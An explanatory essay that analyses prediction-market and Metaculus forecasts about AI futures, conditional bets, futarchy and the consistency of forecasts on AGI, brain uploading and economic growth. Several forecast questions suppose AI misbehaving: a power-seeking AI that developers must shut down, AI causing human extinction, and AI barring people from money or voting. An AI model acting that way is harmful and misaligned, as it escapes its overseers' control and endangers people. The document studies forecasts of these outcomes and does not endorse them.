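In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sorted the possible results of AI into five scenarios. They assigned no probabilities, but forecasters on two platforms have since turned the scenarios into questions. In AI-Fizzle, the technology stalls and disappoints people, much as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI brings change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution but remains a tool, and most of its effects are good. AI-Dystopia has similar technology but more surveillance, heavy job losses and a tiny elite that takes the profits. In Singularia, self-improving AI systems act like benevolent gods toward people, and in Paperclipalypse they wipe people out.

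Two markets on Manifold use these categories, and both resolve in 2150. For *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, the site's moderators will decide the answer. For *Which AI future will we get?*, the creator will use the market's own prices as a guide to the ruling and calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". Metaculus' forecasting question, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), resolves in 2050.

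| World | *Which Scott Aaronson AI world*, December 2025, 77 traders | *Which AI future*, May 2025, 69 traders | Metaculus, July 2025, 230 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 10% | 6% | 11.8% |
| Futurama | 36% | 36% | 27.1% |
| AI-Dystopia | 9% | 9% | 24.7% |
| Singularia | 38% | 19% | 20% |
| Paperclipalypse | 7% | 30% | 16.5% |

The gap between 7% and 30% isn't due to the difference in dates, since Manifold already had Paperclipalypse at 7% on the first market in April 2025. The deadlines can't explain why that market is below Metaculus either, because extinction is permanent and so must be at least as likely by 2150 as by 2050.

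In principle, a trader could have bought "yes" on Paperclipalypse for 7 cents in one market and "no" for 70 cents in the other. If both markets resolved the same way, she would collect a dollar whatever the outcome. One trader pointed out the overlap to anyone who "cares about arbitrage in 120 years". But paying 77 cents in 2025 for a dollar in 2150 is a return of about 0.2% a year, and if the outcome were Paperclipalypse, she would not be alive to collect.

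The price history of *Which AI future will we get?* is erratic. A stored copy of the page dated August 2025 shows fewer traders and less total trading than one dated May. Neither number should fall, so the August copy probably preserves an older version of the page. The table therefore lists the four stored copies in order of total trading rather than date.

| Date of copy | Traders | Mana traded | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
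|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 44 | 2,655 | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| January 2025 | 51 | 3,275 | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% |
| August 2025 (probably older) | 55 | 3,626 | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% |
| May 2025 | 69 | 5,804 | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% |

AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% between the Manifold copy from January and the one with 55 traders, on only 351 mana of trading, about a third of a new user's free allowance. One trader who bought AI-Fizzle commented that 1.2% was far too low because anyone's view of the world could be wrong by a couple of decades. Paperclipalypse then more than tripled, on about 2,200 mana of trading. No news about AI would justify swings like these in a forecast for 2150, and a few people with strong opinions could easily have caused them.

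Metaculus forecasts moved less. In August 2025, with 15 more forecasters, the forecasts for the three leading worlds were within three points of their July figures. The method alone may explain this, since one newcomer can't shift a combined forecast from 230 people very far, whereas one trader can move the price a lot in a market with little trading.

Singularia and Paperclipalypse, the two worlds in which AI outgrows human control, together account for 43% to 50% in every copy of both Manifold markets, including the first Manifold copy from 2024. Traders seem to agree roughly on how powerful AI will become, but the split between benevolent gods (Singularia) and extinction (Paperclipalypse) depends on the most recent trades. Metaculus puts the two at a combined 36.5%, which makes sense because its deadline is a century earlier. The agreement on Manifold is weaker evidence than it looks,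 because the same people may well trade in both markets.

None of these prices follows the formula for rational bettors. Money would be useless in Paperclipalypse and nearly useless in Singularia, where people have unlimited abundance, so both should trade close to zero. Suppose real-money traders accepted the Metaculus probabilities and valued a dollar at 1 in AI-Fizzle and AI-Dystopia, 0.5 in Futurama and nothing in the other two worlds. They would price AI-Fizzle at 24%, twice its probability. Manifold's traders instead appear to be stating opinions, which avoids this distortion but gives people little reason to correct a silly price. Those opinions may also have changed. By June 2026, Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listed 117 traders on the market that had extinction at 30%, so at least 48 people had joined since that price.

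## How conditional bets work and how bettors reason about them

Two people who disagree about whether AI will stall can still bet on what would happen if it did, as long as they agree to cancel the bet if it doesn't. In the earlier example of 100 equally likely futures, AGI arrives by 2050 in 60, and 30 of those 60 also have an upload by 2100. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if there is an upload by 2100, but the platform refunds the 50 cents if AGI hasn't arrived by 2050. The buyer collects $1 in 30 futures, loses her 50 cents in 30 and gets it back in 40. She receives 50 cents on average, which is what she paid, so the fair price of a bet that is refunded if its condition fails is the conditional probability, here 30 out of 60.

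If A is the condition, B is the event and *c* is the price, her expected gain is

P(A) × [P(B given A) − *c*]

The chance of A affects how much she expects to gain, but not whether she should buy. Someone who thinks AGI by 2050 is nearly certain can therefore agree on a price with someone who thinks it is very unlikely.

The other construction needs no refunds. Traders buy and sell two ordinary contracts, one that pays if A happens and one that pays if A and B both happen, and anyone can divide the second price by the first:

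P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) ran the same arithmetic in reverse on play-money markets about the war in Ukraine. One market gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone. Others gave a 5% chance of a declaration and a 6% chance of a launch overall. The chance of both was therefore 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.9%, which leaves 5.1% for a launch without a declaration. No market had directly priced the chance of a launch if NATO made no declaration, but dividing 5.1% by the 95% chance of no declaration gives 5.4%. By these prices, a launch was more than three times as likely with a no-fly zone as without one.

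When two prices are small, a slight change in either can change their ratio a lot. If the contract on both events had traded at 0.4 or 1.4 cents instead of 0.9, the conditional probability would have been 8% or 28%. The ratio is much less reliable when the contracts take years to pay out. With bonds at 5% and ten years to go, traders would not correct the price of either the 0.9% contract or the 5% contract unless it rose above about 40 cents, and the ratio of two such prices could be over 90%.

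Joint contracts use money more efficiently than voided bets. In his slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson splits a dollar into "$1 if troops move" and "$1 if they don't". A trader can use the first piece to bet on war if the troops move, and the second to bet on war if they stay. With voided bets, she would need a separate stake for each. A Manifold post, *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), also recommends replacing voided bets with joint contracts.

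### Unlikely conditions

Suppose a trader could learn from a week of study that a price is ten points too low, and could buy 1,000 contracts before anyone else noticed. If the condition is certain to be met, she earns $100 on average. If it has a 40% chance, she can expect $40, and at 5% only $5. To expect $100 at 5%, she would need to buy 20,000 contracts, and small markets don't have that many for sale.

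A comment on *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* describes why a trader who thinks a price of 10% should be 5% might not bother to correct it if they expect the bet to be called off anyway. The price can stay wrong for years without anyone making a financial mistake.

There are also too many conditions to choose from. Hanson points out in his slides that *N* events give roughly *N*² possible conditional bets, so 20 events give 380. Traders who want to bet on the same pair have to find each other at the same time. He proposes an automatic market maker, a program that always quotes a price for every combination and covers its losses from a subsidy. Its largest possible loss grows only in proportion to the number of events. Traders can then always place a bet, but a week of research on a condition with a 5% chance of being met is no more likely to earn them money.

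### Uploading without AGI

Harlan Stewart's Manifold market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, stood at 38% in a copy from 14 December 2025, with seven traders and 324 mana of trading. A yes resolution requires a scanned brain and an emulation that appears to behave like a human brain, but none of Barnett's tests of memory and personality. The condition concerns only AI that isn't a brain emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* observes that an emulation would itself be a kind of AGI, so without this exclusion every successful upload would break the condition.

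Daniel Eth, who has published papers on whole brain emulation, explained in the comments why he had become pessimistic about emulation. He argued that neurons did not evolve to be easy to copy, so they probably influence one another through many side channels that an emulation would have to reproduce. For emulation to come first, researchers would have to identify and check all of these channels before anyone used the same knowledge to build a different, brain-inspired AGI. Eth thought it would be easier to build such an AGI from a general understanding of the brain. He gave emulation about a 3% chance of coming before any other AGI, and about a 1% chance of doing so by 2053.

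Stewart then reminded him that the market was conditional on no AGI. Eth put the chance of AGI by 2053 at about 60%, with a question mark, which leaves 40% for no AGI. His answer was

1% / 40% = 2.5%

If the 38% price is right and the 40% stays the same, emulation has about a 15% chance of coming first by 2053 (0.38 × 0.40 = 0.152), fifteen times Eth's figure. On Metaculus, 89 forecasters gave uploading a 1% chance of coming before AGI. That forecast appears in a November 2025 copy of a page by will_aldred (2024), though the page's own question is set five years after AGI.

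The division isn't quite right, because Stewart would pay "yes" as soon as an upload happened, even if AGI arrived later. So the bet counts in all the futures without AGI by 2053 and also in those where AGI arrives after an upload. If AGI followed every upload, the denominator would be 41% and the answer 2.4%, a change that hardly matters. The correction matters a lot for an answer of 38%, because the chance of emulation coming first would then have to be about 25%, since 25 / (25 + 40) is roughly 38%.

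The page has no explicit rule for what happens if AGI comes first, which is the more likely case. The title and Stewart's reminder suggest that he would cancel the bet and refund everyone. But the description specifies only when the market resolves "yes", so a strict judge reading it alone might conclude that AGI coming first means "no". The fair price would then be the chance of emulation coming first, which is 1% for Eth. Manifold has also previously announced that creators would lose the power to cancel markets in typical cases.

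The long wait for a payout helps explain why the price still stood at 38% after both Eth and Stewart had bet "no". A "no" contract at that price costs 62 cents and can pay winnings only in 2053. By Eth's estimates, the buyer has a 60% chance of just getting her 62 cents back and a 40% chance that the bet stands, in which case it is worth 97.5 cents on average. She therefore expects to gain about 14 cents, or 23%, over 27 years. That is less than 1% a year, although a refund might come sooner.

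The 38% price also looks suspiciously like a price for the unconditional question. Another market on Manifold had mind uploading before 2045 at 42% with no condition, and the condition should lower the figure considerably. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reports that experts who assume no AGI expect human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, often meaning only a few seconds of simulated activity. With AGI, according to the essay, it might take several years. Most of the early uploads a forecaster can imagine are therefore in futures with AGI, which Stewart's market excludes. Eth's 2.5% is rough, but it seems far closer to a defensible price than 38%.

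### Three worlds without AGI

"No AGI by 2053" covers very different futures. Research might stall on a technical problem, governments might stop it, or civilisation might collapse. Suppose a trader divides Eth's 40 points among these three (the numbers are invented).

| Why there is no AGI | Probability | Chance of an upload | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical stagnation | 20% | 2% | 0.40% |
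| Enforced halt | 12% | 8% | 0.96% |
| Collapse | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 40% | 3.4% | 1.36% |

The conditional probability is 1.36 / 40, or 3.4%. Most of it comes from the enforced halt, on the assumption that a ban on advanced AI would leave brain scanning legal and might move money and talented people into it. Someone who expected the ban to cover emulations too would put a much lower number in that row.

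Traders could raise this price without learning anything about brains. If they came to think a treaty on AI was more likely, and divided the same 40 points into 8 for stagnation, 24 for a halt and 8 for collapse, the price would rise to 5.2%. A reader watching the price could mistake that rise for good news about neuroscience.

The split also makes the 38% harder to defend. Even if an upload were certain under an enforced halt, the total would be only 31% with the other two rows unchanged. To reach 38%, a bettor has to believe that uploads are fairly likely even if AI research has stalled, although tracing a brain's wiring depends on AI software.

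A trader who cares about winning should ignore the 8 points for collapse, as with other bets on catastrophe. That makes her fair price 1.36 / 32, or about 4.3%.

### If a brain arrives first

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to estimate how likely it is that AI progress was fast if somebody digitises a human brain by 2035. In the earlier four-step example, fast progress had a 30% chance, and somebody digitised a brain in 37% of fast futures and about 1% of slow ones. Out of 1,000 futures, about 112 have both fast AI progress and a digitised brain, and about 8 have a digitised brain with slow progress. A digitised brain would therefore raise the probability of fast progress from 30% to 93%. The absence of one would lower it only to 21%, since most fast futures don't produce one either.

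If Monroe is right that an AI boom would draw money away from brain scanning, the counts become about 37 and 15, and a digitised brain raises the probability of fast AI to only 71%. Helm-Burger thinks digitisation is likely either way. If he put its probability at 95% with fast AI and 60% without it, a digitised brain would raise his probability of fast AI from 30% to 40%, because he would have expected digitisation anyway. So a bet on fast AI given a digitised brain is mostly a bet on how much brain scanning depends on AI.

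The reversed bet is useful for working out what somebody who buys digitisation at 34% is committed to believing. It is useful only before 2035, because by then it will be easy to see how AI has progressed without looking at brain scans.

### Evidence and cause

None of these conditional prices says what would happen if someone slowed AI down on purpose. Suppose that a long economic depression would dry up the money for both AI and brain scanning, and that slowing AI has no effect whatever on brain scanning. Out of 1,000 invented futures:

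| | AI slows | Of these, brain digitised by 2040 | AI doesn't slow | Of these, brain digitised by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 160 | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| No depression | 160 | 32 | 640 | 128 |
| Total | 320 | 40 | 680 | 130 |

A bet on brain digitisation that is voided unless AI slows should trade at 40/320, or 12.5%. One that is voided if AI slows should trade at 130/680, or about 19%. Forcing every laboratory to slow down regardless of the economy would leave the probability of digitisation at 17%, so a minister would be wrong to conclude from these prices that slowing AI would reduce it by more than six percentage points. The prices differ because news that AI has slowed raises the chance of a depression from 20% to 50%.

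*Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the chance of a nuclear attack is 1/3 if one candidate wins an election and 1/4 if the other does, even though the voters' choice doesn't affect that chance. The no-fly zone may be another case. Dynomight thinks declaring it would probably make a launch more likely, but it would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and they might then do other dangerous things.

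### Decision markets

Hanson has proposed using conditional prices to make decisions. His 1999 article on decision markets describes the method, which he calls futarchy when a government uses it. For instance, a board could open two markets on its company's future share price. The first is void unless the board dismisses the chief executive, and the second is void unless she stays. The board would dismiss her if the price in the first market were higher.

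In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that the board would be reading the equivalent of the 12.5% and the 19%. A fall in the share price might cause the dismissal, and betting on a later share price doesn't fully solve this, since a dismissal could still reveal something about the board. On this view, people should be as sceptical of conditional prices as they are of a study showing that people with more vitamin D live longer.

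Hanson replies in *Decision Selection Bias* that the gap appears only when the decision depends on information that isn't in the prices. The depression example supports him. If traders already know there is a depression, they will price digitisation at 5% whether AI slows or not, and if they know there isn't one, they will price it at 20% either way. So Hanson would let the decision-makers and their advisers trade, announce the moment of decision, and use prices from just before it. He also sketched many possible relations between a company's value with and without its chief executive, and found that the bias rarely reversed the advice.

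Dynomight's best counterexample has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Contracts on each coin pay $1 for heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but if traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes, they should pay almost $1 for a coin B contract now. If the coin always lands heads, its price will stay high and they will collect $1, and if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

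Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, and traders did bid coin B far above coin A. They corrected the prices once he revealed what coin B was. Dynomight therefore suggested a version in which the market might close on any day, before or after the reveal, so that the misleading price could determine the decision. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both versions give badly biased prices. He blames the order of events, with prices first, information second and the decision last. He would open a new market before each possible decision and include a third option, to wait.

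Both writers agree that random decisions would remove the bias. In Dynomight's version, the organiser rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the organiser decides as she likes. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin flip determines the decision. Traders then have to think about what the decision would cause, because a coin flip isn't affected by a depression or a rumour. Hanson's equivalent uses two dice, and the decision is random only if both land on one, which has a 1 in 36 chance.

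Few people will bother to research a conditional bet that has only a one-in-20 chance of counting. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* reports two possible solutions. The organiser could multiply the stakes by 20 to compensate and buy insurance against the rare large payout. Or she could run 1,000 markets and announce that all but one, chosen at random, will be void, which would let traders use the same money in every market.

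Hanson also proposes a less demanding scheme, in which an organisation randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. One of his readers asked whether traders would also need to bet specifically on the random rejections, and it seems they would. If an organisation would otherwise accept half of all proposals, only about one rejection in 21 would be random, and the other 20 would still reflect what the organisation knew.

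Hanson's precautions suit a decision like a board's scheduled vote on one person's job, but they don't help much with a market on what follows if AI slows. No single person decides whether AI slows, there is no moment just before the decision at which to read the price, and governments are unlikely to make the choice at random. A price conditional on AI slowing is therefore evidence about the kind of world in which AI slows, and people who support or oppose a slowdown would need some other argument about its effects.

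### Choosing conditions worth betting on

Most conditional questions, even well-priced ones, wouldn't change anybody's mind about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find the ones that would. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or on threats to humanity's survival and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each participant first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as reducing the population below 5,000. The interviewer then asked for earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The researchers offered $1,000 for a suggestion that led to one of the most valuable questions.

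The result is a tree, with an early event at the top, later events below it, and a new probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and 13 questions were kept for a longer survey. In that survey, the superforecasters spent around 20 minutes on each question, and 11 experts each answered three or six. Two more questions were added later.

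The ranking measures how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. For a probability *p*, a standard measure of uncertainty is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

A question's score is the expected fall in *H*, as a share of its starting value. One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, gave another event a 0.5% chance, and would have raised her extinction forecast to 10% if that event happened. Her *H* starts at 0.0079 and would average 0.0059 once she knew whether the event had happened, so the question scores 25%. The score would be close to zero for a practically impossible event, even one that would sharply raise her extinction forecast, and for a likely event that would barely change it.

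The table gives the average chance of some of the highest-ranked events, the factor by which each would multiply the risk of extinction, and the score. The experts didn't see the first question.

| Event and deadline | Super-forecasters: chance | Factor | Score | Experts: chance | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response fails, 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | | | |
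| AI bars many people from money, voting, travel, housing or work, 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI, 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| High spending on AI, little attention to safety, 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.5% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI, 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

The last row is a real example of a condition that mixes different worlds. "No aligned AGI" is true if nobody has built AGI, and also if the only AGI is dangerous. The condition lowered the superforecasters' estimated probability of extinction and raised the experts'. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The experts were presumably thinking of dangerous AGI.

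The forecasters disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. The superforecaster with the score of 25% was answering the question about people barred from money or voting, and without her that question's average would drop from 3.6% to about 0.5%. No single person could consistently hold the average views in that row, because an event with a 16% chance can't multiply the risk by more than about six. If it did, the futures containing it would account for more than the entire risk. None of the differences in score between questions was statistically significant. The experts also started from an average risk of 17% and the superforecasters from 0.25%, so it is hard to tell whether expertise or prior worry explains their different rankings.

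By the superforecasters' scores, the new questions for 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from Manifold and Metaculus. That comparison is statistically stronger, although the platforms weren't trying to write questions of this kind. A popular Metaculus question on brain emulation scored 0.23%, so learning its answer would barely change these forecasters' estimates of extinction risk.

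Seven superforecasters later considered every combination of four leading questions. They would multiply their estimate of the risk by almost 11 if all four events happened, and cut it by about 70% if none did. The events may only be warning signs, so preventing them wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by that much. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal or ask participants whether they were.

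The institute also posted some of the questions for traders. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* is about whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Two people had traded a total of 230 mana on it by 9 May 2026. The market probability of near-extinction was 66% if an AI catastrophe occurred and the response was inadequate. For three events, the market also showed the probability of near-extinction both if the event happened and if it didn't.

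| Event | Near-extinction if it happens | Near-extinction if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI bars many people from money, voting, travel, housing or work by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 45% | 13% |

The overall probability has to be a weighted average of the two figures in each row. That average is at most 13% in the revenue row and at least 13% in the shutdown row. Apart from rounding, both rows can be right only if revenue is certain to keep doubling and developers are certain not to shut down any power-seeking AI before 2050. A third trader could profit from the contradiction, but few people would be alive to collect if near-extinction happened, and the market won't resolve the other way until 2100.

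## What linked forecasts imply about AI progress

The weighted average that those Manifold prices violate comes from the law of total probability. The law applies to any event B and any condition A that either happens or doesn't:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

Anyone who knows P(B), P(A) and one of the conditional probabilities can work out the other.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 70% chance. She gives an upload by 2050 a 20% chance overall, and 25% if AGI arrives by 2040. Futures with AGI by 2040 contribute 0.70 × 0.25, or 17.5 points, of her 20%. The other 2.5 points must come from the 30% of futures without AGI by 2040, so she gives an upload a chance of 2.5/30, or about 8%, in those. Her answers therefore imply that an upload is three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't.

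A small change in her answers would shift that implied belief a lot. If she had put the chance of an upload given AGI at 27% instead of 25%, the chance without AGI would be under 4%, and AGI would multiply the chance of an upload by about seven. If she had said 29%, futures with AGI would contribute 20.3 percentage points, more than her total of 20, so her forecasts would be inconsistent.

### Uploading and AGI on Metaculus

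Metaculus has separate forecasts for when AGI will arrive, whether uploading will come first, and whether uploading will have happened by five years after AGI. The Metaculus page for *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) includes an older forecast for the first full emulation of a human brain.

| Question | Forecast | Range | Forecasters | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
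| First general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 | October 2026 |
| Upload within five years of AGI | 4.5% | | 85 | October 2026 |
| Upload before AGI | 0.5% | | 92 | October 2026 |
| Full emulation | November 2073 | January 2042 to 2207 | 173 | October 2025 |

The ranges appear to run from the lower to the upper quartile, since Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019) both label the ends of their ranges "lower 25%" and "upper 75%". In the last row, a quarter of the probability of full emulation therefore falls before January 2042.

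The other three rows suggest a much lower chance, between 3.4% and 5%, that somebody uploads a person by January 2042, either before AGI or within five years of it. They give a 75% chance that AGI arrives by October 2036, in which case the five years end by October 2041. This case contributes 0.75 × 4.5%, or 3.4 percentage points. AGI that arrives later can add at most 1.1 points, and uploading before AGI at most 0.5.

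This leaves out uploads more than five years after AGI, so it doesn't quite contradict the 25%. Suppose the chance of a first upload stays at 4.5% in every later five-year period. Even if AGI arrived immediately, the chance of an upload within 15 years would be 1 − (1 − 0.045)³, or about 13%. Spreading AGI's arrival over the dates in the table lowers that to roughly 8%.

For the probability of uploading to reach 25%, uploading would have to become much more likely after the fifth year following AGI. In more than a quarter of the futures with AGI by October 2036, the first upload would have to come after that fifth year but before January 2042, although many futures with AGI by October 2036 leave only a few years for it.

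The mismatch was worse in 2025. In a November copy of the page for *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024), 76 forecasters gave a 1% chance. With that forecast, the same calculation gives only 3%, assuming AGI arrives immediately. By October 2026 the forecast had more than quadrupled to 4.5% with only nine more forecasters, so that number isn't very solid either.

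### Why the forecasts don't fit together

Part of the gap could come from definitions, since the generic brain Schons expects first would be an emulation but not an upload. If the chance of emulation by 2042 is 25% and the chance of uploading is 8%, about two-thirds of the futures with an emulation by then would have no upload. But forecasters seem to expect emulation to lead to uploading eventually. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected that if anyone emulates a whole brain by 2100, about 75,000 people would be uploaded in the busiest five-year period, with a lower quartile of 302.

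The definition of AGI is less help. Metaculus requires the first general AI to pass a two-hour Turing test and meet other criteria, such as directing a robot to assemble a model car. Forecasters who answered the uploading question may have had something more capable in mind. The five-year period would then start later, leaving even less time before 2042.

In a 2016 Metaculus question, earlier titled *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, 434 forecasters together gave a 1% chance that brain emulation will be the first route to human-level AI. The question resolves yes only if there is a "functioning, lasting, sane" emulated human before any other digital intelligence matches most or all core human abilities. If neither arrives before 2060, the question won't count for or against any forecaster.

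Combining that 1% with the emulation date gives an estimate of how much forecasters expect AGI to help. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by January 2042, at most about one point of the 25% can come from futures without AGI, which caps the chance of emulation in those futures at 1/20, or 5%. The other 24 points come from futures with AGI, where the chance must be at least 24/80, or 30%. The forecasts therefore imply that emulation by 2042 is at least six times as likely with AGI as without it.

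Probably nobody holds that combination of beliefs, since different people answered the different questions. People who forecast the date of the first brain emulation are likely more interested in emulation than the average AGI forecaster, and perhaps more hopeful about it.

Old forecasts are another possible explanation for the quarter of the probability that falls before 2042, but a poor one. The emulation question opened in June 2019, according to Metaculus. It had 173 forecasters in both September and November 2025, and Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019) listed the median as March 2073 in September. Some of those forecasters may not have revised their answers for years. But in 2019 people generally expected AGI later than they do now, so old answers should make emulation look further away.

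The question's closing date may have made the 4.5% forecast lower than it would otherwise have been. The uploading question closes on 1 January 2036, so if AGI arrives after January 2031, the five-year mark will fall after the question closes. Forecasters may therefore have pictured AGI arriving very soon, while brain scanning was still primitive. An AGI that arrived later would have better microscopes and more complete maps of animal brains to start with.

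That alone can't close the gap. AGI by November 2030 contributes 2.3 percentage points. For the total to reach 25% counting only uploads within five years of AGI, AGI that arrived between then and October 2036 would have to lead to one about 90% of the time.

The most likely explanation is that forecasters with little evidence spread the emulation date across several centuries. They put a quarter of the probability after 2207, which is just as hard to reconcile with AGI in the 2030s as the quarter before 2042. Forecasters can more easily answer "almost certainly not" to a yes-or-no question about a five-year period. The 4.5% is at least an answer to a definite question, and seems the better guide to the next 15 years.

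### The AGI that forecasters have in mind

The uploading question belongs to a series of 33 that Metaculus opened in July 2024. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) tells forecasters to assume that AGI hasn't caused extinction unless a question specifies otherwise. The answers give some idea of what kind of AGI people expect.

| Five years after AGI | Median or probability | Quartiles | Forecasters | Date of copy |
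|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economic growth per year | 7.4% | 3.4% to 11.6% | 35 | October 2026 |
| Share of US population employed | 39.7% | 17.7% to 55.6% | 28 | October 2026 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | 6.5% | 3.2% to 8.3% | 35 | October 2026 |
| World energy use (thousand TWh) | 422 | 243 to 967 | 28 | November 2025 |
| Radical life extension widely available | 65% | | 88 | October 2025 |
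| Human extinction | 1% | | 168 | October 2026 |

At 7.4% a year, the world economy would double in just under ten years. About 60% of the relevant US population has a job today, so AGI would eliminate roughly a third of jobs. Energy use would more than double. This AGI would transform the economy, but millions of people would still be poor.

The 65% for life extension doesn't fit well with the rest. A treatment has to go through trials before it is widely available, so five years is very little time. The forecast was only 35% in January 2025, when Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) had 49 forecasters. The question also closes in 2086 rather than 2036, so its forecasters may be thinking of a much later AGI.

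Forecasts for growth after AGI have fallen. In June 2025, a 2024 Metaculus question on the world's real average annual growth five years after AGI had a median forecast of 9.4% and an upper quartile of 23.3%. By October 2026, three more people had answered and the upper quartile had halved.

Forecasts on a separate question suggest that AGI would raise growth much more. In January 2025, Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) had a median of four years between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any earlier year. If the 7.4% is an average over five years, output would grow by 43% in total, and a single year of 25% growth would leave only 3.4% a year for the other four. The two medians could both be right if AGI did almost nothing for the economy until a sudden boom, but few forecasters can have expected that.

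The forecasts of income per person are even stranger, because they seem to conflict with the forecast number of digital people. Eighteen forecasters expected $25,700 for each biological human, and 17 expected $23,800 if digital humans count as people too. If both figures divide the same world output, including digital people makes the population 8% larger. With 8.79 billion biological humans, that implies about 700 million digital people. But the median forecast on will_aldred's page was only 375,000, conditional on there being any.

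Metaculus' dates for different levels of AI are also hard to combine. In October 2026, the median for a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests, was September 2027, and the median wait from that to superintelligence was 28 months. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* noticed a larger version of this problem, with 11 years between weak and general AI but only about ten months between the first AGI and superintelligence.

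The latest dates may be consistent, because adding medians doesn't generally give the combined median. The upper quartile for the wait is nearly ten years, and the possibility of such long delays tends to make the combined median later. A superintelligence without a capable robot might also fail the model-car test.

### Extinction after AGI

Forecasters can't lose points after an extinction, so the 1% is probably lower than their real estimate. The forecast was 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters, according to *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), which also gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity below 5,000 people before 2100. Together, the two forecasts leave almost no risk from AI after the first five years of AGI. But the median date for the last death, if AI does cause extinction before 2300, was February 2046, when AGI would probably be well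 over five years old. Rounding may hide part of the discrepancy, since 2% could mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%.

*'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the post that announced the series, put its writer's probability of doom at around 60%. The writer, who then worked at Metaculus, would defer to the crowd on short-term geopolitics but advised readers of long-term forecasts to look at the reasoning first.

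A forecast that starts from AGI also leaves out any catastrophe that comes before it. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* includes the objection that AI could cause a disaster without meeting a particular definition of AGI. Metaculus' series doesn't cover that risk, which falls under "not A" in the law of total probability.

### Economists' forecasts for three levels of AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked everyone they surveyed about the same outcomes under the same condition, which avoids the problem of different crowds. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, lists 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

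Participants gave a probability for each of three levels of AI in 2030. A capability counted only if AI could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not companies had adopted it.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive taxis wherever people can drive | 47% |
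| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days | 14% |

The other groups had similar expectations. AI experts gave a 62% chance of moderate or rapid progress, members of the public 59% and superforecasters 55%.

Participants then forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first on their actual beliefs about AI and then for each scenario. For the years just before 2050, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% after rapid progress. Treating these as averages, we can work out what economists expect without rapid progress:

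(2.5% − 0.14 × 3.5%) / 0.86 = 2.3%

The economists therefore expect rapid AI progress by 2030 to add only about 1.2 percentage points to growth two decades later. Government and private forecasters typically expect long-run growth of 1.7%, so the economists seem to expect a small boost from AI even without rapid progress.

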